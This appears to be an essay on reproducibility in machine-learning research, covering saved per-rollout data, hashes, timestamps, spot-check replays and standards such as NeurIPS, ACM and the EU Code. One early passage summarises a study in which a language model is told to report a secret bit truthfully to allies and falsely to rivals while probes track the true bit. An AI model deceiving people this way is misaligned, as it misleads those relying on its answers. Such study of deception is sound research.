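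Researchers cannot foresee every question that readers will ask, but they can often save a little more data than their own analysis needs. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers and studied which training images the models learned and then forgot. After every epoch (a pass through the training data), they recorded whether the model classified each image correctly. They also saved each image's loss, margin, confidence and predicted class from the same forward pass. For their larger dataset of 11,788 photographs, these five values per image would take at most 240 KB per epoch, compared with about 45 MB for the weights of ResNet-18, one of their two models.

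Daga and Ramu fitted an exponential forgetting curve to each image. For images that a model had forgotten at least once, the curve explained essentially none of the variation. The saved sequences show that models often forgot an image and later relearned it, whereas an exponential curve can only fall. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of images followed the steady decline that the curve assumes. A release containing only the fitted decay rates would have hidden this pattern.

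Such logs do not contain anything the program did not compute at the time, such as activations. Anyone who wants to add a training run also needs the library versions, because the pretrained weights were loaded through timm, a library whose default weights for a given model name can change between releases.

Jayabahu (2026) released only code and aggregate results for *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In the study, a language model learns a secret bit (0 or 1) from its prompt and is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted on conversations with allies cannot separate the true bit from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same in those conversations. On conversations with rivals, such probes often ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards.

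A backwards probe might track either the answer the model was supposed to give or the one it gave. The two differ only on trials where the model makes a mistake, so those trials could show which one the probe tracks. Jayabahu acknowledges that this comparison is missing from the consolidated results.

The published averages do not settle it either. An instructed version of Gemma-2-9B told rivals the truth about 20% of the time, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.015 for the true bit. A probe that perfectly followed the model's answers could not score below about 0.04 if the truthful answers were spread evenly over both values of the bit, but it could score as low as zero if they all fell on one value. A table with one row per trial would show how the truthful answers were distributed, and would take up a few tens of kilobytes for 1,000 trials.

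### The DeepSteer release

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies which parts of a model's internal state determine whether it refuses a request. The code and data, released in September 2026 as DeepSteer, cover several of the levels in the table. The main experiments ran on an 80 GB A100, but according to the paper's reproducibility appendix, anyone with the saved arrays can recompute every statistic without a GPU.

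Three of the figures can be redrawn with one script, which reads a small committed table for each figure and needs no model or network connection. The script also fixes the date written into each PDF, so that two redraws are identical bit for bit. But these tables hold little more than the plotted points. One of them gives the refusal curve as 0.01, 0.31, 0.26 and 0.27. A reader can check that the figure matches these values, but can't use the table to check whether the values themselves are correct.

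Readers can rerun the analysis from the arrays on Zenodo, a public archive that gives each deposit a permanent identifier. The deposit has 336 files and takes up 2.8 GB uncompressed, about 0.2% of the space needed to store all the study's activations. It includes the effect of each activation patch on each matched pair of requests, the contribution of each attention head and a measurement for each rollout of a reasoning model. The paper's intervals use 2,000 bootstrap resamples with seed 0. Readers can try other seeds, leave out an unusual pair or replace a mean with a median.

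A manifest saved with the files lists the model that produced each file, the figure or claim the file supports, and its SHA-256 digest, a 64-character string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. The manifest also gives the model's commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the repository that holds the model's weights.

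*ReproBridge* (2026), a benchmark of 1,029 tasks in reproducing machine-learning results, requires each score in its reference submissions to be traceable to the code version, the scripts and any edits, the environment and hardware, the configuration and seeds, the raw outputs, and the procedure that extracted the score. DeepSteer's records cover much of this. The appendix describes the hardware, but the metadata fields it lists for each record do not include the GPU.

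Licences limit what the release can include. Some of the texts given to the models were retellings from MORABLES, a collection whose licence forbids commercial use, so Reblitz-Richardson left the data computed from those texts out of the public deposit and supplied instructions for regenerating it. The deposit contains no model weights, and users must request access to one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The deposit does include all the arrays behind the headline results, so these gaps mainly affect readers who want to repeat the steps that came before the saved data.

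Regeneration also depends on the model repositories staying unchanged, which reanalysis does not. The code downloads the current version of each model from its repository's default branch. It stops with an error if the number of layers or the width of the activations has changed. This prevents the program from reading the wrong layer, but it does not verify that the weights are the same. The base and instruct versions of OLMo-3-7B, for example, have the same dimensions, so either would pass the check. If a developer uploaded retrained weights or a corrected chat template, a rerun would measure a different model without warning.

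A reader can download the version that produced the saved arrays by passing the commit hash recorded in the manifest to the download function. It would be safer if the code did this by default. But a commit hash does not preserve the version it identifies, so it is useless if the developer deletes the repository.

### Drummond's objection

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argues that exact repetition is not worth the effort it demands from authors and reviewers. Unlike ACM, he calls exact repetition "replicability" and reserves "reproducibility" for reaching the same result through a different experiment.

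His example is the speed of light. In the 1670s, Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations that involved Jupiter and its moons. Repeating Rømer's observations would not have persuaded them, because their explanations would have fitted the repeat equally well. Most astronomers accepted his conclusion only after 1729, when Bradley found evidence for it in the apparent movement of stars.

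Drummond concludes that the more a second experiment differs from the first, the more power it has. In his view, checking that scripts regenerate a paper's tables and graphs would "do little to validate the work". At best it would deter fraud, which he considers too rare to justify the effort.

He was writing about shared code and experimental records, but the argument is stronger for saved data, because anyone who starts from saved rollouts inherits every mistake made before the save. Running shared code from the beginning at least generates new outputs. If the researcher's program had cut off the last sentence of every word problem, rerunning the analysis on the saved files would still reproduce the 71% exactly. The same would be true if she had sampled five sets of rollouts and published only the best. If sets vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of five is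 about 1.2 points too high on average.

Reanalysis can also reproduce a number that means little. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* counts the positions where a memory-saving method makes the model's predictions depart sharply from normal. One method had seven such positions, all in two of the 48 prompts, and another had none, so the ratio of the second count to the first is 0/7. A bootstrap that resamples prompts leaves out both of those prompts about 13% of the time, which makes the ratio 0/0. The study omitted the 288 of its 2,000 draws where this happened. The ratio is zero in every other draw, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. Rerunning the bootstrap on the same records would give that interval every time, but the paper notes that it does not establish certainty.

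Defenders of exact repetition accept part of the argument. *The Recomputation Manifesto* (2013) agrees that important advances should survive a different experiment, but argues that exact repetition can still be useful, as it would be for the original cold fusion experiments. *Reproducible Pattern Recognition Research* (2016) concedes that reproducibility does not indicate whether a result is correct, but argues that available code makes apparent mistakes easier to check. According to the survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), Drummond has not changed his mind, and in 2018 he called sharing source code unnecessary.

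He is right about scripts that only redraw a table. But a reader with data for each rollout can change the grading, the grouping, the statistic or the probe, which are the kinds of changes he asks for. The reader cannot change any step that came before the data was saved. *ReproBridge* makes a similar distinction. A task may allow an official checkpoint as a starting point, but a score file supplied with the paper never counts as a measurement.

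### Regenerating a random part

A colleague can test the steps before the save without repeating all of them. If a fraction $f$ of the saved rollouts is faulty and the colleague checks $m$ at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty rollout is about

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

With $f = 0.01$ and $m = 300$, this is 95%. The colleague replays 300 rollouts through the named checkpoint, grades them again and compares the activations with the saved ones, within a tolerance for rounding. This takes about 3% of the computing of a full replay. The researcher should publish the data before anyone chooses the 300, so that she cannot prepare those rollouts with special care.

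Wu (2026), in *KL Before and After Mixing*, a study of samplers that generate several tokens at once, reports checks at three levels:

- **Saved results.** On ordinary processors, 82 items, including 61 printed values, came out the same from the saved results on both macOS and Linux.
- **Checkpoints.** Someone who had not helped produce the results recomputed those of 29 of the 216 checkpoints from the weights, without access to the saved results. The numbers agreed to within $1.5 \times 10^{-14}$, even though most of the original calculations had run on H100 GPUs and the check ran on a CPU. Both used 64-bit precision.
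- **Training.** Nobody repeated it. It needs a GPU, and Wu expects a rerun to agree only up to normal variation between training runs.

Wu fixed the list of 29 checkpoints before the check began and made sure it covered every type of problem. The paper does not describe the choice as random, so the check gives no exact guarantee about the other 187. Only file hashes link those checkpoints to their results. Even a random sample of 29 would have missed every faulty checkpoint 23% of the time if 10 of the 216 had been faulty. Wu also lists what the check could not rule out, such as another program writing to the output folder at the same time.

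Spot checks of trained models can take little GPU time. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of 263 released checkpoints, reports that refitting and scoring 15 of them once took 3,368 seconds on part of an A100. At that rate, ten repetitions for one checkpoint would take less than 40 minutes. A reader could repeat this for ten checkpoints in just over 6 hours, while all 263 would take about 164 hours.

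A reader can work only with what the researcher has released. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) provides results from which anyone can recompute every reported statistic in minutes on a CPU, but it provides trained models for only one of five seeds. To check a model from the other four, a reader would have to retrain it, which takes 11.5 to 17 hours on an A40 GPU, including preparation of the text.

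Replaying 300 rollouts does not reveal two of the earlier problems. If the colleague builds the prompts with the researcher's program, it will cut off the same sentence again, so the colleague needs to read some of the prompts or write their own program. Replaying also can't show that the rollouts were hand-picked, because all 300 would be genuine and would pass.

Checking whether a set of samples was lucky requires new samples and a wider tolerance for comparing the results. With 300 new rollouts from different problems and a success rate of 65%, the standard error is about 2.8 points, which is far too large to detect a bias of 1.2 points.

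### Fixing the hashes before the analysis

A digest published with the finished paper shows only that the reader's copy matches the researcher's list. The researcher could have changed the data on the last day and computed the digests afterwards. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* states that matching hashes do not show when the files were frozen. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (2026) warns that a successful hash check verifies the package but does not repeat the experiment.

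If the researcher publishes her digests as soon as sampling ends, before she fits the probe, readers can be sure that she did not drop awkward rollouts after seeing the results.

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, used this method to fix a research plan. Panossian tested whether the layout of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it. On 4 August 2026, before any data existed, Panossian sealed the plan with an outside timestamp, a signed statement that a file with a given digest existed at a given time. Panossian then assigned layouts at random using a number that the US standards agency NIST published later, so the assignment could not have been known when the plan was written. The researcher could also use NIST's public numbers to choose which 300 rollouts a colleague should replay.

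Reblitz-Richardson committed the decision rules for DeepSteer to a public repository before computing the main results, and recorded later changes as dated amendments. This separates predictions from afterthoughts, but a commit date is weaker evidence than an outside timestamp because the committer can set that date.

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. The researcher could timestamp five sets of rollouts and publish only one. To prevent that, she must state beforehand how many sets she will sample and then account for all of them.

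### Keeping the failed runs

Discarding runs that fail on rented machines can bias a result. For example, long rollouts are more likely to run out of memory, and they may come from harder problems. Suppose 4% of the researcher's rollouts crash, and only 30% of those would have been correct, compared with 65% of all rollouts. The success rate among the remaining rollouts would be about 66.5%. If she records which prompts crashed, a reader can see which rollouts are missing and work out how much they could change the success rate.

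Panossian gives an example of such a record. The plan allowed one attempt at each step, but three calculations, each for a different sample, timed out while a local program was checking timestamp files, before it had read any data specific to the sample. Panossian repeated only those three calculations and left the failed check in the published record, with an explanation. All 320 samples were complete, and recomputing 1,280 digests gave no mismatches.

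The matching digests show that the stored files had not changed since the program recorded them, but not that the repeated calculations gave the right answers. Readers can check the answers themselves because the evaluation uses no language model and always gives the same result for the same stored program.

The records also need protection from later reruns. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory* tells readers to unpack a fresh copy of the release for each training command, so new output cannot overwrite the original data. After an interrupted GPU rental, *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* kept the incomplete archive along with both parts of the finished run.

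Readers cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete, because a researcher can leave out a whole run. Omissions are harder to hide when someone else also keeps records. Panossian also retrieved the model provider's record of the input for each of the 320 requests. A researcher who rents GPUs could publish her invoices so that readers could compare the hours billed with the hours logged. Neither the provider's records nor the invoices would reveal work done through a different account.

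## What published reproducibility standards ask for

Where the researcher publishes and who relies on her results determine how much of this record-keeping others can demand from her. Conferences, publishers, academies and governments have set out what a reproducible study should provide. Few of their rules are binding, and hardly any cover a change of GPU.

### Which standards are binding

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they omit its 16-question checklist. Authors answer each question with yes, no or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, so authors must disclose what they did but can make most of the decisions themselves. Beyond disclosure, the conference firmly requires only that every paper offer some reasonable way to reproduce its results.

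ACM's badges are optional. Each journal or conference decides whether to review code and data, and ACM recommends that authors be free to decline. The National Academies' recommendations are advice to researchers. Heil and colleagues proposed bronze, silver and gold levels of reproducibility for machine learning in the life sciences in *Nature Methods* in 2021.

The rules closest to law apply to companies that develop AI models. Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence to it as evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety chapter mainly covers duties that the Act places on providers of the most advanced models, including a duty to evaluate those models. These duties apply whether or not a provider signs the Code.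 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with another year for models released before August 2025.

The researcher did not develop the model she studies, so none of these duties apply to her. They would matter if a developer used her probe to evaluate one of its most advanced models.

NIST has drafted guidance for evaluations more generally, called AI 800-2. Adoption is voluntary, and the agency took comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the EU, wrote this guide for outside evaluators who test what models can do. The researcher's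 study is not such a test, but she also samples answers and grades them automatically, so most of the advice applies to her.

### Code and saved data

NeurIPS requires code only when it is central to the paper's contribution, as with a new benchmark. It asks authors who release code to give the exact command and software environment and to explain how to get the raw, preprocessed, intermediate and generated data. They should also name any experiments their scripts leave out.

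ACM's Artifacts Available badge requires only that the material be relevant to the paper and stored in a permanent public archive. The data behind the figures would be enough, so the researcher could earn this badge with a file of less than a kilobyte. For the Functional badge, reviewers check that the material is documented, complete and consistent with the paper, and that the scripts run. The Results Reproduced badge requires someone other than the authors to obtain the main results, partly with the authors' materials.

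secartifacts' *Badges*, a guide for authors at security conferences, defines what "complete" means when reviewers cannot run a step. It treats a study as a pipeline from data collection to plots, and authors must represent every stage. If they cannot include a stage in full, they supply a simplified version and the full version's output, so that reviewers can run the rest of the pipeline on real data. Reviewers of the researcher's study might sample 20 rollouts to check that her script works, then fit the probe to the 10,000 saved ones.

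The National Academies come close to asking for saved rollouts. Their recommendation, which Chapp and colleagues reprint, covers the input data (or a script that generates them) and the computational steps with their parameters. It also covers the intermediate results of steps that are nondeterministic and "cannot be reproduced in principle".

Whether sampling on a GPU fits that description is debatable. A colleague could in principle recover the text by using the same GPU, software, seed and batches. But if the serving program formed batches as requests arrived and did not record them, nobody could be sure of recreating the conditions. Chapp and colleagues object that saving intermediate data scales badly on supercomputers. That objection would apply to the researcher's 1.3 TB of activations, but hardly to the 82 MB that her probe uses.

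Heil and colleagues' bronze level requires that anyone be able to download a study's data, models and code. The researcher's probe is a model too, so she would have to release its 4,096 weights and one constant, which take up about 16 KB.

In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs because averages alone are not enough. It also asks them to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, which makes it harder to mistake a trial run for a result. It does not ask them to publish the logs.

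According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories of the EU Code must normally have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give those evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients and next-token scores. The evaluators could then regenerate a developer's measurements, but other readers would still depend on what the developer published.

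### Hardware, seeds and determinism

NeurIPS asks authors for the type of processor, the memory, the running time and the total computing used. Authors should also disclose whether preliminary or failed experiments used computing beyond what the paper reports. This information helps readers judge what a rerun would cost. None of the 16 questions in the NeurIPS checklist mentions seeds, driver versions or number formats, so "one A100 with 80 GB, three hours" could be a complete answer for a single experiment.

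The National Academies ask for the operating system, hardware architecture and library versions so that others can repeat the analysis. Chapp and colleagues applied this recommendation to a molecular simulation whose three components may run on separate machines, and concluded that each component needs its own record. They suggest job scripts could collect the information automatically. The researcher may likewise need three records if she samples on an A100, extracts activations on an H100 and fits the probe on a laptop.

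Heil and colleagues' silver level requires authors to make the software installable with one command, record key details of the analysis and set all random components to be deterministic. The gold level also requires that a single command rerun the whole analysis.

Publishing a seed does not by itself satisfy the determinism clause, because the model's output also depends on the batches and kernels. The clause covers only one machine, so the researcher could reach the gold level while a colleague running the same command on another GPU gets different output.

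The International Network's guide is more explicit about why outputs vary, warning that they can differ even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. It says evaluators should record the temperature, the top-k and top-p settings, the model version, the provider, the code's commit hash and any known serving details. It also advises them to run several trials per item and report the uncertainty, but doesn't require them to eliminate the variation.

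### What the error bars cover

NeurIPS asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, such as the division into training and test data, the initial weights or the whole run. This matters because a correct interval can still leave out variation that would appear in a rerun. The researcher's interval captures variation from the choice of test problems, but it does not show how much the 71% would change with another split of the problems, new rollouts or a different GPU.

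The National Academies go further and ask researchers to describe all recognized uncertainties, including those in computation. These would include rounding differences between GPUs, so this is the closest any of these standards comes to a rule about changing GPUs. But researchers may acknowledge an uncertainty instead of estimating it, so one sentence saying that other hardware wasn't tested would be enough.

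According to the International Network, the EU Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies from the evaluation organisation METR, covers all three in a single bullet point. Neither wording specifies how closely results must agree, so a developer could claim reproducibility on the basis of matching tokens, scores or conclusions.

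### Two ways to release the same study

Suppose the researcher is choosing between two releases, both in a permanent archive. The first contains her script, the word problems, the name of the model and the seeds. The second also includes the fitted probe and, for each rollout, the problem, the token IDs, the grade and the activation. Neither specifies the GPU, the exact model version or the serving settings. Her paper explains the bootstrap either way.

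| Demand | Code and seeds only | With per-rollout data | If the GPU changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS: a way to reproduce the main result | Met | Met | Silent |
| NeurIPS: code and data, including generated data | Partly met | Met | Silent |
| NeurIPS: what the error bars cover | Met | Met | Silent |
| NeurIPS: type of GPU and running time | Fails | Fails | Silent |
| ACM: Artifacts Available | Met | Met | Silent |
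| ACM: Results Reproduced | Only if new samples agree | Met for the analysis | Allows a tolerance |
| National Academies: intermediate results | Fails | Met | Silent |
| National Academies: hardware architecture | Fails | Fails | Silent |
| National Academies: recognized uncertainties | Partly met | Partly met | Covered in general terms |
| Heil and colleagues, bronze: data, models and code | Fails | Met | Silent |
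| Heil and colleagues, silver: deterministic components | Fails | Met after sampling | Silent |
| International Network: full logs | Fails | Met | Silent |
| International Network: model version and serving details | Fails | Fails | Silent |
| EU Code, if a developer used the study: reproducibility | Unclear | Met for the analysis | Silent |

The saved data improve the result in seven of the 14 rows. Three rows fail either way, but the researcher could fix them with a few lines of text. Some of the other verdicts are debatable. A venue might refuse the Results Reproduced badge to a study whose reviewers only reanalyzed saved data, and a strict reader of the silver level might count sampling as part of the analysis.

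"Silent" means that the standard gives no rule for judging the rerun. If a colleague samples new text on an H100 and the probe scores 70.4%, most of these standards give no way to decide whether that reproduces the 71%.

### Identical bits or a stated tolerance

Reviewers of research artifacts usually accept approximate agreement. ACM says exact agreement is "not required, or even expected". At one security conference, according to secartifacts, reviewers try to generate results that fall within an allowed tolerance and support the main claims. ACM SIGMOD, which represents database researchers, expects identical running times only if its reviewers have identical hardware. Otherwise, the overall behaviour has to match the paper's conclusions.

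The National Academies, by contrast, expect bitwise identical results in most cases. Hernández González and Colom (2023), in *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals’ Policies and Software/Data Management*, give a definition of computational reproducibility under which similar data, the same code and the same software environment produce exactly the same bits. That definition leaves out hardware, and two GPUs running the same software can produce different bits. Hernández González and Colom acknowledge that floating-point results differ between systems and want assessments to account for this.

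The best argument for requiring identical bits is that any mismatch then needs an explanation. A tolerance wide enough for rounding can also hide a bug, such as the failure to restore part of a program's state that Jadhav's resumption test could not rule out. Requiring identical bits also avoids having to decide whether two results with different bits are scientifically equivalent, which Chapp and colleagues say a program's records may not be enough to settle.

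A common rule of thumb, used by secartifacts, counts a number as reproduced if the reviewers' value is within 5% of the published one. For the researcher's 71%, that allows anything from 67.45% to 74.55%. Her result would still pass if a bug made 71 of the probe's 1,420 correct predictions wrong. A rerun at 68% with an interval from 64% to 72% would also pass, even though it would reverse her conclusion.

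The best argument for allowing a tolerance is that getting identical bits depends on circumstances unrelated to the claim. Requiring identical bits would mean rejecting sound work because the reviewers had rented a different GPU. It would also rule out new samples, which are a stronger test than repeating the old ones. Xu and Chen's rerun on a second GPU would have failed this requirement, although all nine verdicts stayed the same.

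Much of the disagreement disappears if standards demand exact agreement only for reanalysis of saved data. For regeneration on another GPU, a tolerance is the only practical choice, but it should follow from the sampling error instead of a fixed percentage. If the two runs have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, a reasonable limit for the difference is

$$t = 2\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}.$$

With standard errors of 0.7 percentage points each, the limit $t$ is about 2 points, while the looser 5% rule allows 3.55. For rare events, the 5% rule is too strict. Suppose each of 10,000 rollouts has a 2% chance of ending without an answer. The rule would allow a difference of only 0.1 points, but the sampling error of the difference is about 0.2 points, so a correct rerun would fail about 60% of the time. The limit $t$ would be 0.4 points.

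If the limit is based on sampling error, a very small rerun would pass almost regardless of its result. The colleague therefore also needs a minimum sample size, which they can calculate from an equivalence margin.

It is harder to settle whether a standard should require deterministic sampling on the original type of GPU. Batch-invariant modes make this possible for many models and add little to the cost of 10,000 rollouts. The requirement seems reasonable for a study of this size, with an exemption for hosted models and very large runs. Requiring the same across GPU types would often mean replacing the arithmetic the researcher wanted to study.

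### What to report

Together, the standards cover most of what a colleague would need to know, but they leave out several settings that can change the text or the activations. The last column of the table below names standards that require or recommend each item. "Inferred" marks items that none of these standards list but that follow from the causes of variation.

| Item | What the researcher would state | Listed by |
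|---|---|---|
| Device | GPU type and memory for each step | NeurIPS, National Academies |
| Number of GPUs | How many shared the model | Inferred |
| Software | Operating system and library versions | National Academies |
| Driver | GPU driver and CUDA versions | Inferred |
| Kernels | Attention implementation and deterministic settings | Inferred |
| Precision | Number format of weights and arithmetic | Inferred, though the International Network mentions quantisation |
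| Batch settings | Batch sizes, or whether a batch-invariant mode was on | Inferred |
| Model revision | Version and, ideally, commit hash of the weights | NeurIPS and International Network for the version; the hash is inferred |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-k and top-p | International Network |
| Seeds | Seed for each random step | Implied by Heil and colleagues' silver level |
| Generator and item order | What the seed was applied to | Inferred |
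| Error bars | Method and sources of variation | NeurIPS |
| Saved data | Files, formats and where to find them | National Academies, NeurIPS |
| Failed and discarded runs | How many, and why | NeurIPS for their computing; International Network for discarded settings |
| Agreement | Tolerance and decision rule, set beforehand | Inferred |
| Claims that need regeneration | Results that the release cannot reproduce | secartifacts |

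For the last item, secartifacts asks authors to say which results reviewers cannot reproduce from the release, and why. Reviewers could use the researcher's saved data to reproduce the 71% and its interval, but they could not use it to check whether layer 20 would have given a better probe or whether the model would again solve about 65% of the problems.
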